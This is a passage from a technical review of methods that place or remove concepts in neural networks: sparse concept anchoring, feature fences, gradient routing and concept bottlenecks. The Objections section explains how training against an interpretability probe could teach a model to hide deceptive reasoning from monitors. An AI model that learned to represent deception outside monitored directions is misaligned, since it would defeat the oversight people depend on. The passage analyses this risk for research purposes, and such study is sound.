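The representation of red moved to the anchor, and accuracy on the equations stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored baseline. Fraser also strengthened the constraints until accuracy fell, and reports that the constraints in the main experiments were well below that strength. But the anchor had two side effects.

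Attraction alone pulled the whole set of colours towards the first axis, not just red. Adding the anti-subspace term made colours unlike red nearly perpendicular to the anchor again.

The anchor loss was averaged over all hidden states in a labelled equation, so it also pulled "+", "=" and "blue" towards the anchor as strongly as "red". When the first colour was red, every position in the equation came to point towards the anchor. Applying the loss only to the first colour worked well, but in natural language there is rarely such a simple rule for choosing where to apply it.

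Fraser's solution was to replace the average with mellowmax pooling, used here as a soft version of the minimum. If L₁ to Lₙ are the anchor losses at the n positions, the pooled loss is

L = −(1/ω) log[(e^(−ωL₁) + … + e^(−ωLₙ))/n]

The positions closest to the anchor have the smallest losses and receive most of the pull. A larger ω concentrates the pull more strongly on them. Suppose the loss in "red + blue = purple" is 0.2 at "red" and 1 at each of the other four tokens. A plain average gives each position 20% of the pull. With ω = 2, "red" receives 55% and each of the others 11%. With ω = 10, "red" receives 99.9%.

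The pull settled on the red token, even when either of the two colours could have triggered the label. It might have settled on "=" instead, because at the start of training no position is much closer to the anchor than any other. The anti-subspace term probably helps. Since "=" occurs in every equation, the repulsion acts on it constantly and the anchor only rarely, whereas the red token appears in a large share of the labelled equations. Only the softest pooling that Fraser tried, which spread the pull most widely across positions, kept the alignment graded by redness in every run.

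The transformer needed simpler schedules than the autoencoder. A constant anchor weight worked, and so did half the training time. The repulsion still had to change over time, because spreading the same total amount evenly over training lost the grading between more and less red colours. Fraser fixed the methods and hypotheses of all six anchored experiments before running them. Several hypotheses failed and led to changes in the next design, so the final recipe is less likely to be a chance success selected from many unreported attempts.

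As of the update from about August 2026, Fraser had not yet tested whether suppressing the anchored direction stops the model from completing equations with red. The model may therefore use the representation of red along that direction, or it may only keep an unused copy there, like the network in the earlier scorecard.

In *SCA2*, the project's code repository, Fraser (writing as z0u) plans to anchor an operation such as addition and test suppressing it. A later experiment would ask the model to judge whether "red + blue = purple" is true. Fraser hopes suppression will stop the model from producing an answer but leave it able to recognise a correct one. If the same held for a dangerous capability, the model could recognise the behaviour but not carry it out.

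### Objections

Many concepts don't lie along a single direction. The subspace loss addresses this, and the colour experiments offer some support for it. Fraser and Wielopolski confined hue to two dimensions and then ablated both. The network lost hue but kept brightness, with error rising by 0.16 to 0.33 on the four hues in their results and by 0.00 on black, grey and white.

However, they knew beforehand that hue is a circle and needs two dimensions, whereas nobody knows how many "deception" needs. Fraser suggests reserving more dimensions than a concept is likely to use and letting the network learn how many to fill, but regards this as speculative. Reserving them would at least give later analysis a smaller space to search.

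Bypass is a more serious problem in a transformer. The autoencoder has only one route from input to output, and the anchor is on it. In a transformer, a later token can pick up information about "red" through attention and store it in another direction of its own hidden state. The anchored state can also hold a second copy of the concept, because if its alignment with the anchor is 0.8, its perpendicular part still has length 0.6. Perfect alignment would prevent this second copy, but it would also give all red examples the same hidden state, so the model couldn't distinguish dark red from bright red.

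Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether anchoring can resist this. Fraser's transformer experiments apply the anchor at all layers, which makes a bypass harder but doesn't exclude it. A new probe trained after suppression would show whether another copy of the concept exists.

The method's most attractive promise may be that an operator can calculate the side effects of removing a concept in advance, but the possibility of bypass limits this too. Fraser argues on Manifund that no other method for placing concepts during training allows such a calculation. Gradient routing, the nearest alternative, controls which weights an example may update, and researchers have to measure the effects of removal afterwards. With an anchored concept, an operator can use the geometry to calculate exactly how far suppression moves each hidden state. In the autoencoder, this distance was enough to predict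 the error because only a small decoder followed. In a transformer, the effect also depends on how the later layers process the changed state.

Another objection comes from AI safety. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off a probe that detects deceptive reasoning in its hidden states, the model can either become honest or represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. Training on interpretability signals may therefore teach a model to hide deception and make those signals useless for detecting it. For this reason, some researchers call it "the most forbidden technique".

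Fraser replies that anchoring doesn't penalise a concept, but only encourages the network to represent it in a particular place. The interventions come after training, so training doesn't reward the network for hiding the concept. This seems right for the anchor loss but is less convincing for the repulsive terms, which penalise any example that has a component along the reserved direction. A labelled example of deception is also pulled towards the anchor, but an example that the labeller missed is only pushed away. The most subtle deception is probably the least likely to be labelled, so the repulsion could move the cases that matter most away from where people would look for them. Relaxing the repulsion later in training reduces the problem. The reply also covers only the anchoring itself. If a developer later rewarded the model for low readings along the anchor, that reward would create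 an incentive to hide the concept.

It is also unclear how many concepts a model could hold this way. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that only a small fraction of what a large model represents matters for safety, so a few anchors might be enough. Ten reserved dimensions would take up about 0.35% of the 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b, but there would be too few dimensions to give each of the 33,000 concepts that Madsen and colleagues annotated its own.

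The loss terms may start to conflict long before space runs out, especially for concepts that naturally overlap, such as deception and persuasion. Fraser and Wielopolski call this an open question, and their experiments anchor at most two concepts at once. The schedule for isolating red alone had ten hand-set points. If every concept needed its own schedule, ten concepts would require about a hundred points.

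Abstract concepts pose further difficulties. People disagree more about what counts as deception than about what counts as red, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect that concepts with a more complicated geometry may need a larger share of labels. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, worries that the project could reach small language models too late and then move to large ones too soon. He is also wary of going straight to something as abstract as deception. Hoogland once employed Fraser and recommended the project to a funder. Fraser now plans to begin with sentiment, formality and refusal in a small language model. The next stage would add anchors to an existing open-weights model. If the argument for starting early is correct, anchoring should be harder there because the model will have lost plasticity early in training.

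## Reserving dimensions or weights for a concept

Fraser's transformer experiments anchor one colour in a model that only completes colour equations. Other researchers have reserved places for concepts in models that write ordinary text, in two ways. A feature fence sets aside a few dimensions of the hidden states, and fine-tuning trains them to flag which concepts the text involves. Gradient routing controls which weights each training example may change. If this confines the learning of a concept to certain weights, developers can later delete those weights.

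### Sixteen flags in Phi-3-Mini

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 hidden-state dimensions in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, for five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming). Each concept has between one and four neighbouring dimensions, which are meant to hold a fixed positive value when the text requires knowledge of the concept and zero otherwise.

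The 50,000 training texts were synthetic. Ye and Cui assigned each one a random subset of the five concepts, then had other language models write the texts to match. Every text was therefore already labelled for every concept, with no separate annotation. Generating the texts also let them include indirect cases, such as a text about "the world's most popular domestic pet" that never uses the word "dog".

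Training had two stages. In the first, Ye and Cui overwrote the fenced dimensions with the correct flags at every layer, so the model could learn to use them before it had to produce them. In the second, they stopped overwriting and added a position loss to the ordinary prediction loss:

Ω_position = (1/32) × the sum over layers k of (1/16) × the sum over fenced dimensions d of (h_k,d − t_k,d)²

Here h_k,d is the model's value in dimension d at layer k, and t_k,d is the target. A dog dimension with target 2 and value 1.5 adds 0.25 to the inner sum, as does a cat dimension with target 0 and value 0.5. The weight of this loss increased gradually during training, and all 3.8 billion parameters were trainable.

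The model's flags were reliable from layer 5 onwards. They were less reliable in earlier layers, probably because those layers did not yet represent what the text was about. Ye and Cui then forced flags on or off while the model was writing. When asked for a funny story with no flags forced, the model wrote about an inventor and a parrot. With "animals" and "dogs" on, it wrote about a dog named Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. When asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, it talked about cooking.

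These examples are striking, but they are only a handful of sample completions. Ye and Cui give no success rate for forced flags and no comparison with random edits of the same size. The result is also less surprising than they suggest, because using the flags lowers the ordinary loss. Each label describes a whole text, so in the first stage the model can read from the flags, at the start of a story, whether dogs will come up, which makes the next words easier to predict. Training therefore encourages the model to use the flags, although Ye and Cui argue that nothing in it requires this.

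Reserving 16 dimensions raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only slightly, from 11.04 to 11.16. Reserving 64 raised it to 12.04, and reserving 128, which is 4% of the dimensions, raised it to 12.22, an 11% increase. At about three dimensions per concept, 128 dimensions would hold roughly 40 concepts.

### Information outside the fence

The model could still store the same concepts in its other 3,056 dimensions. Ye and Cui claim that it gradually stops storing them there. They argue that if a feature is reliably available in one place, a second copy wastes dimensions the model could use for something else, so training removes it.

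They tested this with linear probes at layer 10. Before fencing, probes on all 3,072 dimensions averaged 82.3% accuracy. After fencing, new probes on the 3,056 unfenced dimensions averaged 71.9%. Among the flagged concepts, accuracy fell most for cats, from 77.8% to 59.7%, and least for programming, from 97.5% to 93.2%. It fell by only 1.6 points for finance, which had no flag.

Much of the information about each concept is therefore still outside its reserved dimension. If each concept occurred in half of the texts, guessing would score 50%, and probes on the other dimensions would keep about two thirds of the original margin over guessing, so clearing the dimension reserved for programming would be a poor way to remove knowledge of programming.

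The cause of the fall is also uncertain, because there was no control model fine-tuned on the same texts without the position loss. Those texts were written around the five fenced concepts and not around finance, so the fine-tuning data alone might have changed how the model stores the five. The finance result makes a general loss of information unlikely but doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Choosing which weights may learn

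During training, a gradient tells the optimiser how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some gradients depending on the example. If a is one entry of a layer's output, their code replaces it with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) equals a but passes no gradient backwards. The total is always a, so the prediction doesn't change. With m = 1 the weights that produced a learn as usual, and with m = 0 they receive no learning signal through that entry.

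In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model from scratch and, wherever the next token was "California", blocked the gradients through every residual dimension but the first in layers 6 to 18. They labelled no other token and set no target value for that first dimension. After training, the output-layer rows closest to the dimension's axis included those for "California" and for related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a number to the dimension made the model write about California.

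Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens, such as "RNA" and "virus", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight feed-forward blocks, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion initially damaged general ability more than the targeted knowledge. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and then retrained it briefly on two biology examples. The remaining increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on general text, so the removal was selective only after the repair.

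### Examples without a label

An alternative is data filtering, which removes unwanted texts before training. It works well when the labels are complete, but the model still learns from any unwanted text the labels miss. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing tolerates missing labels because of an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved weights can predict something, unlabelled examples of it produce little error, so the other weights learn little from them.

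A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates how this works and where it fails. It predicts a + b, the correct answer is 1, and both weights start at 0. Labelled examples change only the reserved weight a, while unlabelled examples change a and b equally.

- If the labelled examples come first, a reaches 1. Later unlabelled examples produce no error, so b stays at 0.
- If half the examples have labels and the order is random, small training steps lead to a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. Deleting a leaves a third of the knowledge in place.
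- If the unlabelled examples come first, both weights reach 0.5. The error is then already zero, and labelled examples change nothing.

Absorption can therefore prevent a second copy from forming, but it doesn't remove one that already exists.

Real networks can do better than this one, because neurons that specialise in a topic respond more strongly to it and so receive more of its updates. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. The paper's variant, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. Text labelled as Spanish updates only these weights. Text that is certainly English runs with the reserved weights set to zero, and all other text trains the whole network.

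Leakage here is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to see to match the model after deletion, as a percentage of the unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data. For filtering, it is 100% by definition. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the training data contained 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the labels were missing, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

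Shilov and colleagues also varied how often English text was wrongly labelled as Spanish. Their method was usually somewhat worse than filtering at predicting English, but it removed more Spanish unless all the Spanish text was correctly labelled.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested the effect of missing labels in a model with 800 million parameters. Their method, GRAM, gives every layer a small feed-forward module for each sensitive domain, alongside the large shared one. The domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from a domain always trains that domain's module and, in this experiment, also trains the shared weights half the time.

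Roland and colleagues express ability as a fraction of the ordinary model's training. A score of 0.60 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. With half of the labels missing, GRAM's average score on removed domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. Much of the 0.60 that remains after removal comes from general language skill. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, models that had never seen a topic still scored 0.78 on it.

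### Whether existing copies fade

If absorption can't remove an existing copy, something else must erode it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) propose in *Memorization Sinks* that interference from other training texts does this. They wanted models to learn from repeated texts without memorising them. Some neurons in their network are active for every text, and each text also activates its own subset of "sink" neurons, chosen by an identification number. Updates from other texts disturb what the shared neurons have memorised, but the sinks keep what they memorise because they are off most of the time. Once the sinks predict a text well, training on it does little to refresh the shared copy.

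In small experiments, the loss on memorised stories with the sinks switched off first fell and then began to rise late in training, as expected if the shared neurons had memorised the stories and then lost them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. The method still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identification number, but worked less well at 50%.

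The sinks experiment is better evidence that copies fade than the probes on Phi-3-Mini are, but it concerns memorised texts, and the copies disappear because other texts overwrite them. Ye and Cui think copies disappear because dimensions are scarce.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles 100 sink neurons per layer from a pool of 8,000, so two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks per layer (100 × 100/8,000). Replacing an article's sinks with those of the most similar article removed most facts that appeared only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also contained. The result was close to that of retraining without the article. But a concept such as deception appears in many texts, so the shared neurons would keep learning it. Moving the concept into sinks would require giving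 all texts about it the same identification number, as Ghosal et al. did for the Harry Potter books.

### The cost to other abilities

*Memorization Sinks* also contains the main criticism of strict gradient masking. When repeated texts could update only reserved neurons, the rest of the network learned more slowly because it received no signal from those texts. Removing the reserved neurons then made general predictions worse. The other neurons had trained with the reserved ones switched on and had come to rely on them, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. Co-adaptation could explain why deletion in the virology experiment so badly damaged performance on general text.

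Later methods reduce the problem by running at least some general text without the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues tested theirs on English Wikipedia, trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model. They converted each loss into a compute penalty, where 38% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less training compute. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on all other text.

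| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related fields | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Filtering improves performance on general topics because the filtered models spend the freed compute on more general text. Gradient masking slightly reduces performance on general topics and reduces it much more in neighbouring fields, though less than the broad filter does.

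The removal was also hard to undo. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model on biology. This took 350 steps after either gradient masking or the broad filter, but only 50 after RMU, a method that pushes a finished model's hidden states on the unwanted topic towards a random direction.

Masking has another drawback for a developer who also wants to offer a version with the biology intact. Before deletion, the masked model already had an 85% penalty on biology, because a few reserved weights had to learn most of it. Looser masking cut this penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

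GRAM suits this purpose better because its modules add capacity for each domain. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that switching modules off gave results close to filtering at every size. GRAM needed one training run to produce the five versions that took five runs with filtering, and its general performance was close to the ordinary model's. Several modules also worked together without reducing each other's performance. But the largest models were trained only once each, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology with the virology module on, which the researchers attribute to the model's settings.

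The reserved weights can be chosen at random instead of forming a module. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) routed the personal details of invented people into randomly chosen sets of weights, each covering 5% of the eligible weights, in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Benchmark scores changed little. Existing unlearning methods mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details, but a simple method that used the known locations erased the details well.

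### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All of these methods act while a model learns the material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts gradient routing to models that have already learned it. The paper uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward block contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Its method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, starting with copies of the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and both kinds of text update the router.

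One of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, originally scored 83.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Deleting the new experts after this training left it at 62.9%. A light round of RMU brought it down to 32.4%, and putting the experts back raised it to 80.8%. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 82.4% to 77.2% in the model without the new experts. Across the three models tested, more than half of this fall came from biology and health questions.

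A comparison with randomly chosen experts supports the claim that the new experts hold hazardous knowledge. Deleting the new experts from another model, Intern-S2, lowered its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

The 62.9% result fits poorly with the idea that models drop redundant copies. Although the new experts reliably supplied the knowledge, the model kept about 65% of its original margin over guessing without them. The test is imperfect because Jin and colleagues froze the attention blocks and several other parts while moving the knowledge, so any copies there could not fade. Still, the result suggests that adding new weights for a concept late in training won't by itself remove the concept from the old ones.

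In the durability test, fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions raised the score of the model treated only with RMU from 44.1% to 78.3%, and that of the REX model from 32.4% to 42.8%. However, Jin and colleagues had put the new experts back for the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, which someone who downloads the public model can't do. When the researchers fine-tuned the stripped model directly, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly where it had been before the RMU step. The same happened with Intern-S2, but the third model, Gemma 4, stayed well below its earlier score. In two of the three models, then, fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step but not the effect of deleting the experts.

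### Values or updates

A fence constrains activation values so that a concept must be visible in a specified place, but the model can also store it elsewhere. Gradient routing constrains weight updates to control where learning can happen, and most versions don't require any readable signal that the concept is present. Fences are therefore the more natural choice for monitoring and steering, and routing for removal.

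The position loss and gradient routing also respond differently to missing labels. The position loss treats an unlabelled text about dogs as a text without dogs and trains the flag towards zero. The repulsive terms in Sparse Concept Anchoring cause the same problem. With gradient routing, the unlabelled text trains the whole network, and absorption may direct much of what the network learns from it to the reserved weights. Gradient routing can also use crude labels, such as a list of 20 tokens or the topic of an article. A fence needs every text to be labelled for every concept, which was easy for Ye and Cui only because they had ordered the texts themselves.

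Reserving dimensions for a concept can fail while appearing to work, like the regulariser in the earlier scorecard. Only setting those dimensions by hand and training new probes on the other dimensions can expose the problem. Failures of routing to reserved weights are easier to detect, because the model left after deleting those weights can be compared with one trained without the material. If it predicts text on the topic much better than that model, knowledge has leaked into other weights. If it predicts general text much worse, the other weights probably depended on the deleted ones. Fast relearning of the topic is another warning sign, and it can reveal knowledge that a test immediately after deletion misses.

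## Concept bottlenecks and the leakage problem

A feature fence leaves thousands of other dimensions through which a concept can still reach the output. A concept bottleneck closes those routes. The network first computes a score for each concept on a fixed list, and everything after that layer receives only the scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design for deep networks. They write it as two functions:

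concept scores ĉ = g(x)

prediction ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, such as a text or an image. Each training example comes with true concept labels c as well as the correct answer y, so there are two losses. The concept loss measures how far ĉ is from c, and the task loss measures how far ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concept labels and, separately, teaches f to predict the answer from the true labels. Only after training does f receive scores from g.
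- Sequential training finishes g first and then trains f on the scores that g produces.
- Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise task loss + λ × concept loss.

On knee X-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs, all three predicted the severity of arthritis about as well as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint bottleneck 19.9% and the independent one 24.0%.

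### A classifier with three concepts

Suppose a classifier reads job applications and predicts whether a company will invite the applicant to an interview. Its concepts are management experience, programming and team sports, and f is a weighted sum:

s = 3 × management + 2 × programming + 1 × team sports − 3

The probability of an invitation is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). One applicant gets scores of 0.2 for management, 0.9 for programming and 0.8 for team sports, so s is 0.2 and the probability is 55%. A recruiter then notices that the applicant ran a kitchen with twelve staff, so the management score from g was too low. Changing that score from 0.2 to 1 raises s to 2.6 and the probability to 93%.

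Such corrections worked well on the X-rays. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten scores with the true values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. With all ten replaced, independent training gave the best predictions, because its f had been trained on true concept labels. However, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out, standard bottlenecks treat the concepts as independent once the input is known, so correcting one score doesn't change the others, even for related concepts.

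### How a score comes to carry more than its name

Now suppose that the company's past invitations favoured men and gender is not on the list of concepts. Joint training can encode gender in the team-sport score by giving men who play a team sport 0.95 and women who play one 0.55. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as correct when concept accuracy is measured. The concept loss for each of these women is 0.60 instead of 0.05, but with λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds less than 0.006 to the total loss. If encoding gender lowers the task loss by more than that, training will favour it.

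This is leakage, and a perfect numerical attribution doesn't reveal it. The team-sports score contributes exactly 0.55 to a woman's s, and setting that score to zero lowers s by exactly 0.55, but the name "team sports" describes only part of what the score encodes. Madsen and colleagues, whose "sports" example this extends, therefore treat leakage as a failure of the description and not of the causal prediction.

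Leakage also interferes with corrections. Setting the team sports score to 1 for everyone who plays erases the gender information hidden in the score. Removing it is desirable here, but a model that relies on hidden information can become less accurate when someone corrects its concept scores. Koh and colleagues saw this in an X-ray model trained jointly with λ = 0.01, whose error rose slightly when they inserted the true concepts.

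A formal definition compares the score with the true label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage for concept i as

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Inter-concept leakage is the same comparison with another concept in place of y. A low value can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, measured task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based variant, but the variant scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

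Two papers from 2021 showed how common leakage is. In one, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained X-ray models with a single concept each and compared them with an oracle, a predictor that receives the concept's true value. For one concept, the oracle's error in predicting severity was 0.80, while the joint model's was 0.44. A joint model with all ten concepts reached 0.42, so the single concept score carried nearly as much information about severity as ten scores did.

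Margeloiu and colleagues argued that sequential training does not reward g for encoding the answer. But their sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explained how this can happen. They used images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, and chose "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. The true labels were therefore always "no" and could not help to predict whether a digit was odd or even. After sequential training, f still predicted odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The score for "is a 4" depends on how closely an image resembles a 4, which reveals something about the digit's shape. So g can leak information even when its training doesn't reward leakage, as long as f learns from continuous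 scores.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to train f on the true labels, as independent training does, so that it never learns to decode the scores. A hard bottleneck goes further and gives f only zeros and ones. With a cut-off at 0.5, the scores of 0.95 and 0.55 both become 1 and the gender information disappears. Hard labels can still leak information, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about an image.

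*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares joint and hard bottlenecks on the bird photographs. A joint model with λ = 0.01 identified the species in 82.1% of images, and a hard bottleneck in 79.5%. But the joint model got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of images, against 68.0% for the hard one. Part of the gap in species accuracy arises because the hard bottleneck predicts each concept separately, so it can predict that an animal has both fur and scales. When Havasi and colleagues let each prediction depend on the earlier ones, species accuracy rose to 81.7%, and the share of images with every concept right rose to 81.4%. By their timings, training this version took about five times as long as training the joint model.

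An unlabelled channel passes f extra activations with no assigned meaning, which can supply information that hard labels can't because the list of concepts lacks it. Koh and colleagues warned that f might read a named concept from the channel, so that correcting the concept's score would have little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga observed this in bird models with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations. An extra loss term fixed this. It is the task loss computed with the true labels in place of the scores, and it rewards f for using the labelled positions. With this term, accuracy was 73.3%, against 47.6% for an independent bottleneck without the channel, and corrections worked again. Havasi and colleagues had found that corrections worked with an unlabelled channel even without this term, probably because their f received true labels throughout training.

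Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage is less accurate and still gives only a partial explanation. This argument works well for bird classification. In the hiring example, however, gender also helps to predict past invitations, so it could count as benign leakage under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, which requires only that the extra information be useful and separate from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

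Another remedy penalises dependence between the named concepts and the unlabelled channel. Concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024, need such a channel because no list of concepts covers everything in an image or a text. As Madsen and colleagues describe them, an orthogonality loss pushes the channel's vectors to be perpendicular to those of the concepts. But perpendicular vectors can still hold the same information. If a concept's strength is a, the vectors (a, 0) and (0, a) have a dot product of zero, yet a can be read from either. Penalising mutual information would be stricter, but mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend penalising it between concepts only if the concepts really are independent, since otherwise the penalty would remove true relationships.

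Concept whitening doesn't need a bottleneck. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, transform a layer's vector z into

z' = QᵀW(z − μ)

Subtracting the mean μ and multiplying by W gives every axis a variance of 1 and makes the axes uncorrelated. Any rotation preserves both properties, so training can choose the rotation Q that gives examples of "airplane" the highest average value on one axis and examples of "bed" the highest on another. Training alternates between optimising the main task and updating Q. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset.

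In four image networks, whitening changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points after one further pass through the training data. The average cosine similarity between examples of different concepts was 0.05, compared with about 0.74 in a standard network. But uncorrelated axes can still share information. If one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another holds its square, their correlation is zero, although the first determines the second. Mahinpei and colleagues whitened a digit classifier and could still predict each of three concepts from any of the axes. Whitening therefore gives concepts known directions with little extra training or change in accuracy, but it does a poor job of keeping other information out of those directions.

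### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added concept layers to pretrained language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They built one version of these models, called CB-LLMs, for classifying text and another for generating it.

For classification, ChatGPT listed between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A sentence-embedding model turned each concept and each text into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors was the concept's score for that text, with no human labelling. Sun and colleagues trained the concept layer to reproduce these scores. They then set negative activations to zero and trained a linear layer to predict the class, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero.

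Using the raw scores lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. A correction step recovered nearly all of this by setting a concept's target to zero if the dot product was negative or if ChatGPT had listed the concept under a class other than the text's true one. But this step also makes the concept targets depend on the true class. Suppose a reviewer loves the lobster but gives a bad rating because of the price. If "amazing flavors" is on the list for positive reviews, its target for this text is zero, even though the text praises the flavour. The neuron then learns something closer to "amazing flavors in a positive review". This leakage comes from the targets, so training f on them separately wouldn't remove it.

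Human raters scored how well neurons matched the texts that activated them most strongly. The average was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a bottleneck based on earlier methods. However, those texts would probably match even if the neurons also encoded the class. Sun and colleagues also removed the concept "overpriced" from a review classifier, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices. The other 21% may be a sign of leakage, or that model may have missed some complaints.

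The text-generating version is based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its concepts are just the datasets' class labels, such as four news topics, and an unlabelled channel carries everything else needed to predict the next word. To keep the topic out of this channel, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the topic from it, while training the channel to make the classifier give every topic equal probability. They steered the finished model by setting one topic's neuron to 100 and the others to zero. They then had it generate text without a prompt and checked the text's topic with another classifier.

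| | SST2 (2 classes) | Yelp (2) | AG News (4) | DBpedia (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, unconstrained | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Classification accuracy, CB-LLM | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Steering success, CB-LLM | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success without adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity of written text, unconstrained | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
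| Perplexity of written text, CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |

The steering results confirm Koh's warning about unlabelled channels. Steering usually worked with the adversarial classifier, but without it the output layer relied on the channel and the topic neurons had much less influence. Even with the classifier, a more flexible probe might find the topic in the channel.

Sun and colleagues measured perplexity with the original Llama 3 and consider the differences too small to affect quality, because incoherent text reaches about 500. However, the perplexity for Yelp nearly doubled. They also list the unconstrained model as not steerable, although adding a topic's direction to its hidden states might have steered it. The results therefore show that adversarial training helps a bottleneck, but they don't show that a bottleneck is easier to steer than an ordinary model.

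*Concept Layers* (2025) criticises CB-LLMs for being specific to one task, placing the bottleneck only at the last layer, and depending on an external language model for their concepts. Steerling-8B, the 2026 model from Madsen and colleagues, is not limited to one task because it learns its concepts from general text during pretraining, but the other two criticisms still apply.

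## Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model around a concept layer

*Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, February 2026) introduced a model of the same name with 33,732 named concepts and a concept layer that was in place from the first training step. The CB-LLMs of Sun and colleagues had at most a few hundred concepts and were built on language models that were already trained. Madsen and colleagues later documented how Steerling-8B was built, from the labels to the test results, including several mistakes.

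### Making the labels

No existing list of concepts covered web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers together. Madsen and colleagues therefore built Atlas, a pipeline that derives its list from the texts themselves:

1. Atlas splits 6.6 million sampled documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gives each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, such as "fishing techniques".
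2. An embedding model turns the 14 million distinct tags into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into 80,000 groups. Mistral rates the coherence of each group, and about 17,000 groups fail.
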